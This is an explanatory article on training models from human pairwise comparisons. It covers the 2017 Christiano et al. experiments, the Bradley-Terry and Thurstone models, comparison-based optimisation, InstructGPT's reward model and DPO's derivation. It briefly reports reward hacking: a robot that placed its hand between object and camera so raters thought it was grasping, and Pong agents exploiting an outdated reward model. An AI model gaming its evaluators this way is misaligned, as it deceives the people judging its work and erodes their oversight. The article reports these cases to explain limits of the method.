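# Training models from human pairwise comparisons, and the analogy to choosing between two noisy parameter settings by loss

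## What are the two procedures, and who first connected them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine-learning model on people's opinions of its outputs. In its most common form, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. Another family of training methods compares two versions of the model itself, each with slightly different parameters. A computer measures how well each version performs, and the better one is kept. The two procedures look alike, and at least one researcher who worked on learning from human feedback described both in a single paragraph.

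A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters form a vector θ with d entries, and in a large language model d is in the billions. Training means changing θ. Researchers call a model a policy when it chooses among possible outputs or actions. A policy gives each option a probability, and a computer then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

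Improving θ requires a way to measure how good it is. A loss is a number computed from a model's performance on data, such as its average error in predicting tomorrow's temperature, and the goal of training is to make it small. A reward is a number to be made large, such as the points in a video game. If the loss depends smoothly on the parameters through a known formula, a computer can calculate its gradient, the list of d slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises. Shifting every parameter slightly against its slope then lowers the loss. Most deep learning (training networks with many layers) works this way.

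For some tasks, nobody can write the measure down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct one. A person watching the robot can still judge it, either with a score, which is a number for a single output on a fixed scale (such as seven out of ten), or with a comparison, which puts one option above another without giving a number.

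### The two procedures

The 2017 paper applied the human version to deep reinforcement learning, in experiments on simulated robots and Atari games. Its training loop has three parts that run at the same time. The policy acts, and trains to raise the scores that a second network, the reward model, gives its behaviour. A person watches two short clips of that behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far, so that its scores predict which clip people prefer.

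So the person's verdict changes the policy only indirectly, by changing the reward model. Christiano and colleagues used a reward model because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they considered it far too expensive to have a person supply the reward for all of it. Once trained, a reward model can rate any amount of behaviour without further human input.

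The second procedure makes two copies of the current parameters θ and adds a perturbation, a small random change, to each copy. It runs both copies on the same data, keeps the one with the lower loss, and discards the other. It then repeats these steps from the copy it kept. It needs neither a person nor a reward model.

For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters, θ = (2.0, 5.0). Random noise changes one copy to (2.1, 4.8), with a loss of 0.84, and another to (1.9, 5.1), with a loss of 0.91. The first copy has the lower loss, so it becomes the new θ. The procedure doesn't compute a gradient or use the size of the difference between the losses, so the step would have been the same if the second loss had been 8,400. In this basic form, the two copies can both have higher losses than the original θ, and the procedure still keeps the better one. Practical versions have ways to avoid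 this.

Methods of this kind are called zeroth-order methods because they use only evaluations or comparisons of a function, without computing its gradient. A comparison oracle is a source that indicates only which of two parameter settings is better. In the toy example, the oracle is a program that subtracts one loss from another, but the definition also allows a person to be the oracle.

### From verdicts to values

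A pile of verdicts of the form "A beat B" is awkward material for training a reward model, which has to output numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every option has a hidden value, a for option A and b for option B, and that the chance of a person preferring A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

The curve is the logistic function, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. Its effect is easiest to see in numbers.

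| Gap a − b | Chance that A wins | Odds on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

Near zero the curve is almost a straight line, and the chance exceeds one half by about a quarter of the gap. Far from zero the curve flattens, so increasing the gap from 5 to 6 hardly changes the chance.

Christiano and colleagues liken their predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or a gap of about 2.3 on the scale in the table.

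The formula depends only on the difference between the two values. Nathan Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on human feedback, that adding the same constant to every value leaves every probability unchanged. A reward model's output of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to another output, such as 2. The second procedure has the same property, since adding 100 to the loss of every parameter setting would never change which copy wins.

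Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, to estimate values from verdicts. Suppose A beats B in 73 comparisons out of 100, and B beats C just as often. The best-fitting gap for each pair is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so the model predicts that A will beat C roughly 88 times in 100, although nobody has compared the two.

A reward model has to score too many and too varied options to store a value for each in a table, so a network computes the value from the option itself. Training adjusts the network to make the observed verdicts probable. In the form Lambert gives, the loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the person's verdict. The loss is 0.31 if the network scored the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point below. Because this loss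 has a gradient, ordinary deep learning methods can be used to minimize it.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect around twenty derivations of the Bradley-Terry formula in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. One of the simplest, which they credit to a 1955 paper by Good, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds on A against B are 2 to 1, and the odds on B against C are 3 to 1, then the odds on A against C should be 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Log-odds can add up along every chain only if each option has its own value and the log-odds between two options equal the difference between their values, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The assumption rules out a population of raters who tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

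The idea behind the formula appeared earlier, in Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. He started from the fact that the same observer, shown the same two specimens on different occasions, sometimes favours one and sometimes the other. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The distance between two specimens on the scale can then be calculated from the proportion of judgements that favour one over the other. In his simplest case, where the impressions of all specimens fluctuate equally widely and independently of one another, a specimen that wins 76% of the time lies one standard deviation above its rival. The zero point is arbitrary,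 and Thurstone placed it at one of the specimens.

This way of measuring works only where people disagree, with each other or with themselves. If A beats B every time, the record shows that A is better but puts no upper limit on how much better. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition that, however the options are split into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other at least once. Otherwise, the estimated values diverge to infinity. A noisy rater's choices therefore give information about the size of a difference that a perfectly reliable rater's would not. The computer in the second procedure is a perfectly reliable rater, because it compares two exact losses on fixed data.

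Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. It differs from Thurstone's model in the link function, the curve that turns a difference in value into a probability. Bradley-Terry uses a logistic curve, while Thurstone's model uses one derived from the normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues note that in practice the two usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice matters little for a report of who prefers what.

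### Christiano's note, and some earlier texts

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described the general idea before the experiments in a short blog post, *Optimizing with comparisons*. He imagines rating an AI system's action on a scale from 0 to 1, finds that this "feels really hard", and proposes comparing two actions instead. The post's exact date is uncertain, but it is one of 41 listed in the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he last edited on 2 February 2016. In the post, he also calls the method a very simple change to existing training procedures that people could already make, which fits a date before the 2017 results.

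The note replaces the rating with a function C(a, a′) that takes two options and returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the first option is better, a negative number means the second is, and swapping the options flips the sign. The function may also return only +1 or −1, indicating just which option is better. Christiano then observes that comparisons can evaluate a proposed perturbation of a model or select among several candidate models, and adds that "for most optimization approaches, this is all we need." This passage discusses human judgement and perturbed parameters together. It doesn't specify how to compare two whole models, but the natural way is to show the rater an output from each.

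He sketches two ways of turning C into training. One uses gradients. It draws two outputs, a and a′, independently from the current model and changes the parameters to raise the expected value of C(a, a′), treating only the first output as dependent on the parameters. Both outputs come from the same model, so each is equally likely to win, and the expected value of C is exactly zero whatever the parameters are. If both outputs were treated as dependent on the parameters, the gradient would therefore be zero. Holding the second output's distribution fixed gives training an achievable aim, which is to beat the current model.

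The other sketch, an evolutionary one, keeps a population of candidates and defines the fitness of candidate x as the average of C(x, y) over opponents y drawn from that population. With verdicts of +1 and −1, a candidate that wins 70 of 100 comparisons has a fitness of 0.4. Fitness is relative to the population, so the same candidate will score lower a few generations later, when its opponents have improved.

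Both sketches also cover the case in which a true numerical value V exists, because one can then set C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′). If a and a′ are parameter settings and V is the loss with its sign reversed, the sign of C gives the same winner as the second procedure. If V is instead a rater's hidden value for an output, C is the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Christiano also uses game theory to address the case in which no such V exists.

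He thought the most important application was to learn a function that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer, and to train the model against that function. The 2017 experiments used a similar design, and the later work developed this gradient sketch with a learned judge. That paper included no experiment on the remark about perturbations.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht saw the connection some years before Christiano's note, in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012). They started from the problem of minimizing a function without its gradient, and their algorithm uses only comparisons of which of two points has the lower value. They proved that it is near optimal for strongly convex functions (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), and that noisy function values would give no faster rate of convergence than comparisons do. One use they had in mind was "optimization based on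 paired comparisons from human subjects", which is the second procedure with a person making the comparisons.

Picbreeder, a 2008 website that Christiano and colleagues cite among their precedents, combined the two ideas in practice even earlier. Visitors pick the pictures they like, and a program breeds mutated variants of the small networks that drew them. The visitors see only pictures, but their choices determine which parameters survive. So no single text deserves the credit for joining the two ideas. The note adds the proposal to use comparisons as a general replacement for ratings in training AI systems, with gradient methods and evolutionary search as two ways of doing it. The link has since become a common motivation in optimisation theory. For example, Zhang and Li (2024), in *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions*, study an oracle that returns only which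 of two points has the larger value, and they cite training on human feedback as one reason to study it.

So far, the two procedures resemble each other only loosely. In the first, a rater compares outputs, and many of these judgments train a reward model before a gradient step updates the policy. The second compares parameter vectors, and a single comparison determines the next step. Both record only which option is better, not by how much. The question is how much of the mathematics they share, and how much of the likeness comes only from using the word "comparison" for both.

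## How did Christiano et al. (2017) train agents from human comparisons?

Keeping the better of two perturbed copies of a model takes only a few lines of code. Christiano et al.'s method has many more parts, most of which exist because human answers are slower and more expensive to collect than simulated experience.

### Three processes at once

At each timestep, an agent in the 2017 experiments received an observation, such as the latest frames of an Atari game, and chose an action. The team withheld the reward that the environment would normally return and ran three processes in parallel.

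One process is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward model supplies the reward at every timestep. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm could be used, but the reward model keeps changing as people make more comparisons, so behaviour that earns a high reward early on may earn little later. Christiano et al. used policy gradient methods because they had already worked with changing rewards. These methods make sampled actions more or less likely depending on how well they turned out.

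Meanwhile, another process takes pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater, who presses an arrow key for "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The two clips usually begin in different situations, since the team did not assume that it could reset the simulator to a chosen state. A rater may therefore have to compare an agent that is winning with one that has almost lost. The written instructions told raters to ignore how the agent got there and to decide only on "events you actually witness in the clip." Extra lives earned an agent no credit, and an agent that was already dead when the clip began counted as playing at an average level.

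The remaining process trains the reward model on the stored answers. None of the three waits for the others.

### From an answer to a reward

Raters judge whole clips, but training the policy requires a reward at every timestep, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a clip's value is the sum of the rewards of its timesteps. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums that the reward model gives two clips, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference R₁ − R₂ gives P(1 over 2), the chance that a rater prefers the first clip.

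Each answer enters the data as two weights, μ₁ and μ₂, which add up to 1. A choice of the first clip gives (1, 0), a choice of the second gives (0, 1), and a tie gives (½, ½). The team threw away pairs marked "can't tell". Training then makes the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible over all stored answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)].

People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, but the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability when the gap in predicted reward is large. Christiano et al. therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, and replaced P with 0.9 × P + 0.05 before taking the logarithm.

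Suppose the reward model gives two clips summed rewards of 2 and 1. Under the plain formula, the chance that a rater prefers the first clip is 73.1%, and the adjustment lowers it to 70.8%. If the rater chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.708, or about 0.35. If the rater chooses the second, the loss is about 1.23. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, about 0.79. The lowest possible loss for a tie is 0.69, when the two sums are equal, so training on ties moves the sums closer together.

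The adjustment hardly matters when the gap is 1, but it has a noticeable effect when the gap is larger and the rater picks the clip with the lower sum.

| Gap R₁ − R₂ | Plain chance of choosing clip 1 | Adjusted chance | Plain loss if the rater picks clip 2 | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

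The adjusted formula limits the loss on any one answer to about 3, whereas under the plain formula a single mistake on an easy pair could outweigh dozens of correct answers.

A rater picks the better clip without saying which moment decided the choice. An Atari clip has 25 timesteps, and in the plain formula the loss has the same slope with respect to the reward of each, so one training step pushes all 25 rewards in the winning clip up with equal force and those in the losing clip down. The rewards of different moments separate only over many comparisons. Shooting an enemy ship appears more often in winning clips than in losing ones, so its reward rises, while empty space appears about equally often in both.

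The two clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward at every timestep doesn't change which clip the model predicts people will prefer. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary, as it is for Bradley-Terry values. The team scaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

### Choosing which pairs to show

The team usually trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the stored answers, drawn with replacement. The policy's reward was the average of the three outputs, after rescaling. For each network, the team also held back about 37% of the answers and tuned a penalty on large parameters until the loss on those answers was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A much higher ratio would have meant that the network was memorising the training answers.

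The team also used the three networks to choose which pairs to show the rater. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, computed each network's prediction for every pair, and sent the rater the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, a pair goes to the rater if the networks put the left clip's chance of winning at 90%, 50% and 10%, but probably not if all three put it at 50%, because the predictions are the same even though the outcome is uncertain.

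A quarter of the robotics comparisons and 500 of the Atari comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. After that, the rate of comparisons fell steadily. In Atari, it halved by 5 million frames and would reach a tenth of its starting value by 45 million. The schedule is a compromise between having a usable reward model at the start and saving some comparisons for situations that only a better agent reaches.

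### What the agents learned

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward, so the team could hide the reward from an agent and still use it to measure how well the agent did. For each task, the team compared three sources of feedback. The first was contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips. The second was a program that produced synthetic labels by always choosing the clip with more true reward. The third was the true reward itself, which other agents trained on directly as a benchmark.

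To make the test fair, the team removed other clues about the goal. Standard versions of the robotics tasks end when the robot falls over, which gives a learning algorithm information about what to avoid. The team replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to discover. It also covered the score display in the Atari games and dropped a penalty for large motor forces from the robotics rewards, because forces aren't visible in video.

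The eight robotics tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "Ant" walk. With 700 labels, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did clearly better. Raters had been told to put standing upright first, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

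With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, which is odd because the labels contained no information beyond that reward. The team suggested that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the policy gets guidance sooner. In the conference version, they added that changes in the scale of the rewards, or the settings that encourage exploration, might also explain the result.

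The seven Atari games were harder. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched ordinary reinforcement learning or came close. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels got near that level but took longer. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never reached it. The human raters gave 5,500 labels per game. On most games, agents trained on these labels did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The team listed mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons.

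In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a driving game in which the player must overtake other cars, the agent trained on human labels beat the benchmark algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it seldom receives the true reward. Raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) for the AI company DeepMind, counts both Qbert and Breakout as failures.

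The method was ultimately meant to teach behaviour for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300. According to OpenAI's post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, which produced a successful flip that looked less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

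These results have some weaknesses. Each human-labelled curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average three to five runs. Christiano et al. themselves gave the feedback for the new behaviours and for two of the robotics tasks. Raters could also be misled. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. OpenAI fixed that case by adding thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

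### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the agents with synthetic labels to see which parts mattered. They also tried training the reward model on true scores instead of comparisons, and the results differed between the robot tasks and the games.

Training the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of the run did the most striking damage. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. This happens because the improving policy reaches situations that are missing from the early clips, where the reward model's outputs are little more than guesses. Leike and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning then steers the policy toward situations where those guesses are too high. Fresh labels correct the overestimates as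 they appear. A program that measures the loss of two perturbed copies doesn't have this problem, because it measures each new pair directly.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. On the robotics tasks, they tried single frames instead of clips and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. They also report that cutting clips to less than one or two seconds hardly saved any time per answer, because raters needed a moment to understand even a very short clip. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly linearly with length. The team therefore aimed for the shortest clip at which this linear growth had begun.

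Choosing the pairs on which the networks disagreed most was the least convincing part of the design. On some tasks it made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. The three networks' predictions can differ because a pair is informative, but also because it shows something strange that the agent will rarely encounter again. Christiano et al. called the method a crude approximation and left a better rule for later work, one that would estimate how much an answer is likely to improve the policy.

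### How a few thousand answers covered millions of steps

Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 timesteps per second. Watching all of it would take a person about 23 working weeks.

The reward model makes up for the small number of human answers by using each one many times. On the team's hardware, it processed about one stored label for every 10 timesteps of play, or 5 million over a full run, so each of the 5,500 labels was used about 900 times on average. More importantly, the reward model supplied a reward for all 50 million timesteps, including the vast majority that no person ever saw. Christiano and colleagues describe this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour. The agent needs millions of attempts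 to discover how to play, but a computer can run those without human input. People only have to establish what counts as playing well, which takes far fewer answers. A comparison of two perturbed copies of a model, by contrast, is used for only one update.

Christiano and colleagues also reduced the time people spent on each comparison by showing them clips of behaviour. In earlier work, Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare entire runs. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons but took less than ten times as much human time.

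Christiano and colleagues have given two figures for the share of the agent's interactions that received human feedback. The paper's abstract gives less than 1% in the preprint and the conference PDF, but about 0.1% on the conference website, as does the post by Leike and colleagues. The experimental details suggest that "less than 1%" is right for the main Atari experiments and roughly right for the backflip and Enduro, while 0.1% is too low for all three. In Atari, 5,500 pairs are 11,000 clips of 25 timesteps each, so raters saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million timesteps, or 0.55%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, which is slightly more than 1% of the roughly 70 hours of experience that OpenAI reports. The Enduro agent that kept level with other cars trained for only 4 million frames. If a frame there means one timestep, raters saw up to 1.6% of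 them.

The paper's conclusion gives the saving in human feedback as roughly a factor of 1,000. For the Atari games, the saving was a factor of about 180, counting the timesteps a person watched. It was a factor of about 9,000 if a person would otherwise have had to give a separate reward at each of 50 million timesteps, rather than 5,500 answers. The paper's figure lies between the two and is best read as a round number.

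Human time was no longer the main obstacle. Christiano et al. estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of labels would have saved less than the cost of computing for one run.

### Do people judge a clip by its summed reward?

Inferring rewards from people's answers depends on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards, usually called the partial return. This sum doesn't account for where the agent starts or ends up. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a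 clip, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return, even though most people would presumably choose the other clip.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest total reward that an agent could still collect from situation s. If actions have predictable results, then

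regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)).

Suppose an agent loses 1 point on every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start 10 steps from the goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split between them. The regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the first clip and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the second. Applying the same logistic curve to the difference in regret gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

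To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. They explained the rewards as amounts of money, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these slightly better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. A model that always assigns 50% to each path had a loss of 0.69. A loss of 0.57 means that the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 corresponds to about 54%, so both models failed to predict much of what people chose.

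The difference mattered more when data were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into smaller sets, learned a reward function from each, and computed the best policy for it. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 90. The comparison somewhat favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, its policies did worse than random movement.

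They also proved that preferences based on summed reward can leave the right behaviour undetermined, however many a researcher collects. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and otherwise wins a prize. A rater who never errs and judges by summed reward will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Random errors help because their frequency indicates how large the differences in reward are, as in Thurstone's method.

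Errors don't help with another of their cases, a constant added to every reward, which cancels when two clips of equal length are compared. Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and every step before that has a reward of -1. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Yet the preferences predicted from summed rewards stay the same for clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks, although their stated reason was that endings reveal the goal.

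Regret, however, assumes that the rater can recognise the best possible behaviour, which is doubtful in a difficult game. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a compromise in which people add up the rewards in a clip and then estimate how well the agent they are watching would do from the clip's last state onwards. This requires a guess about that agent rather than knowledge of a perfect one, and it still favours the clip that ends closer to the goal.

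The wording of the question can also change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran new experiments with the delivery game. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", with nine people in each group. The second wording moved answers towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Teaching people to calculate the sum also moved their answers that way. The 2017 instructions told raters to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there, so they probably also brought answers closer to the formula.

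This remedy has limits. In a follow-up study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge a different game. The regret model fitted the answers of people without this training better than the summed-reward model fitted the answers of people trained to use sums. In the original game, the answers of people trained to use sums also produced poor reward functions, which the researchers attribute to the same problem of preferences that don't determine the behaviour. The choice between regret and summed reward matters less for language models, where the rater usually judges a complete response instead of part of a longer course of action. Assmus and colleagues note that most researchers working on robots and games have kept the summed-reward assumption of 2017.

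## How are language models trained from comparisons?

A language model is a policy that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The prompt is the model's situation, and the whole answer is its action. Raters usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt, so each answer needs one reward rather than one for every timestep.

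Researchers mainly use two methods. One uses a reward model, as the 2017 system did, and the other trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

### Training against a reward model

OpenAI used a reward model to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the reward model was trained on the comparisons in these rankings. A ranking of four answers, for example, contains six comparisons. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and a policy gradient algorithm called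 PPO adjusted its parameters to earn higher rewards.

A reward model for text is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number for the whole answer. Developers train it with the same logistic loss as other Bradley-Terry reward models. Lambert notes that they usually use each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting, whereas the 2017 Atari runs used each label about 900 times.

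The language model then trains to maximise a quantity with two terms:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the current model π, r is the reward model's output, and E stands for the average over prompts and answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the current model writes. It starts at zero and grows as the model moves away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference. In practice, developers subtract β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each answer. If training has doubled an answer's probability, the deduction is 0.69β.

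*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the language model's answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, because without it the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The table gives the probabilities that maximise the objective for three values of β.

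| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 57% | 28% | almost 0% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 31% | 38% | 0.01% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 12% | 34% | 99.99% |

With β = 10, the model's probabilities hardly change. With β = 1, answer B is the most likely even though C has the higher reward, because C had a low starting probability. With β = 0.1, the reward far outweighs the starting probabilities.

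A real model has far too many possible answers for such a table. A computer also can't calculate the objective's gradient by passing slopes back through the text, because each token is a discrete choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling answers, scoring them, and making the better ones more likely.

The method worked well for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT about as often. Its scores fell on some standard language tests, including translation from French, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They also caution that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences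 of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

### Removing the reward model

In the table, the starting probabilities and the rewards determine the trained probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues instead recovered the rewards from the starting and trained probabilities. The result was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

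The derivation starts from the policy that maximises the objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy, π*, is the best one because the objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero.

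Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

For β = 1 in the table, the logarithms of the probability ratios are −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z, which is 0.77.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Let w be the answer that the rater chose and l the one that the rater rejected. Substituting the trainable model π for π* and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice gives the DPO loss:

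loss = −log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that β log(π/π_ref) takes the place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward, r̂. The loss has an ordinary gradient, so the language model can train on a fixed file of comparisons without writing any new answers.

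For one comparison, the gradient is

−β σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) [∇ log π(w|x) − ∇ log π(l|x)].

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, at least when the two effects don't interfere. The factor in front weights each comparison, and it is greatest when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward. At the start, π equals π_ref, both implicit rewards are zero, and every comparison has a weight of 0.5. With the common setting β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.12 once the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen by 20, and rises to 0.88 if they have fallen by 20. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

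"Wrong order" here refers to how each answer's probability has changed since the start of training, not to which answer is now more likely. Suppose training moves the chosen answer from 1% to 2% and the rejected one from 10% to 8%. The chosen answer now has the higher implicit reward, so the weight is below 0.5, although the model is still four times as likely to give the rejected answer.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. They used the language model GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. It chose DPO's summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. These gains were modest, but DPO is a much simpler procedure than PPO.

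### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, not on either probability alone, so training can reduce the loss while making the chosen answer less likely. The table below shows two very different training results that have the same loss when β = 1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Chosen ÷ rejected | Loss |
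|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 | 0.69 |
| Good result | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 | 0.18 |
| Bad result | 10% | 1% | 89% | 10 | 0.18 |

In the bad result, the other answers gain 19 percentage points of probability, and the loss doesn't restrict which answers these are. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the probability of chosen answers "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to another wording of the same answer, but the probability can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning.

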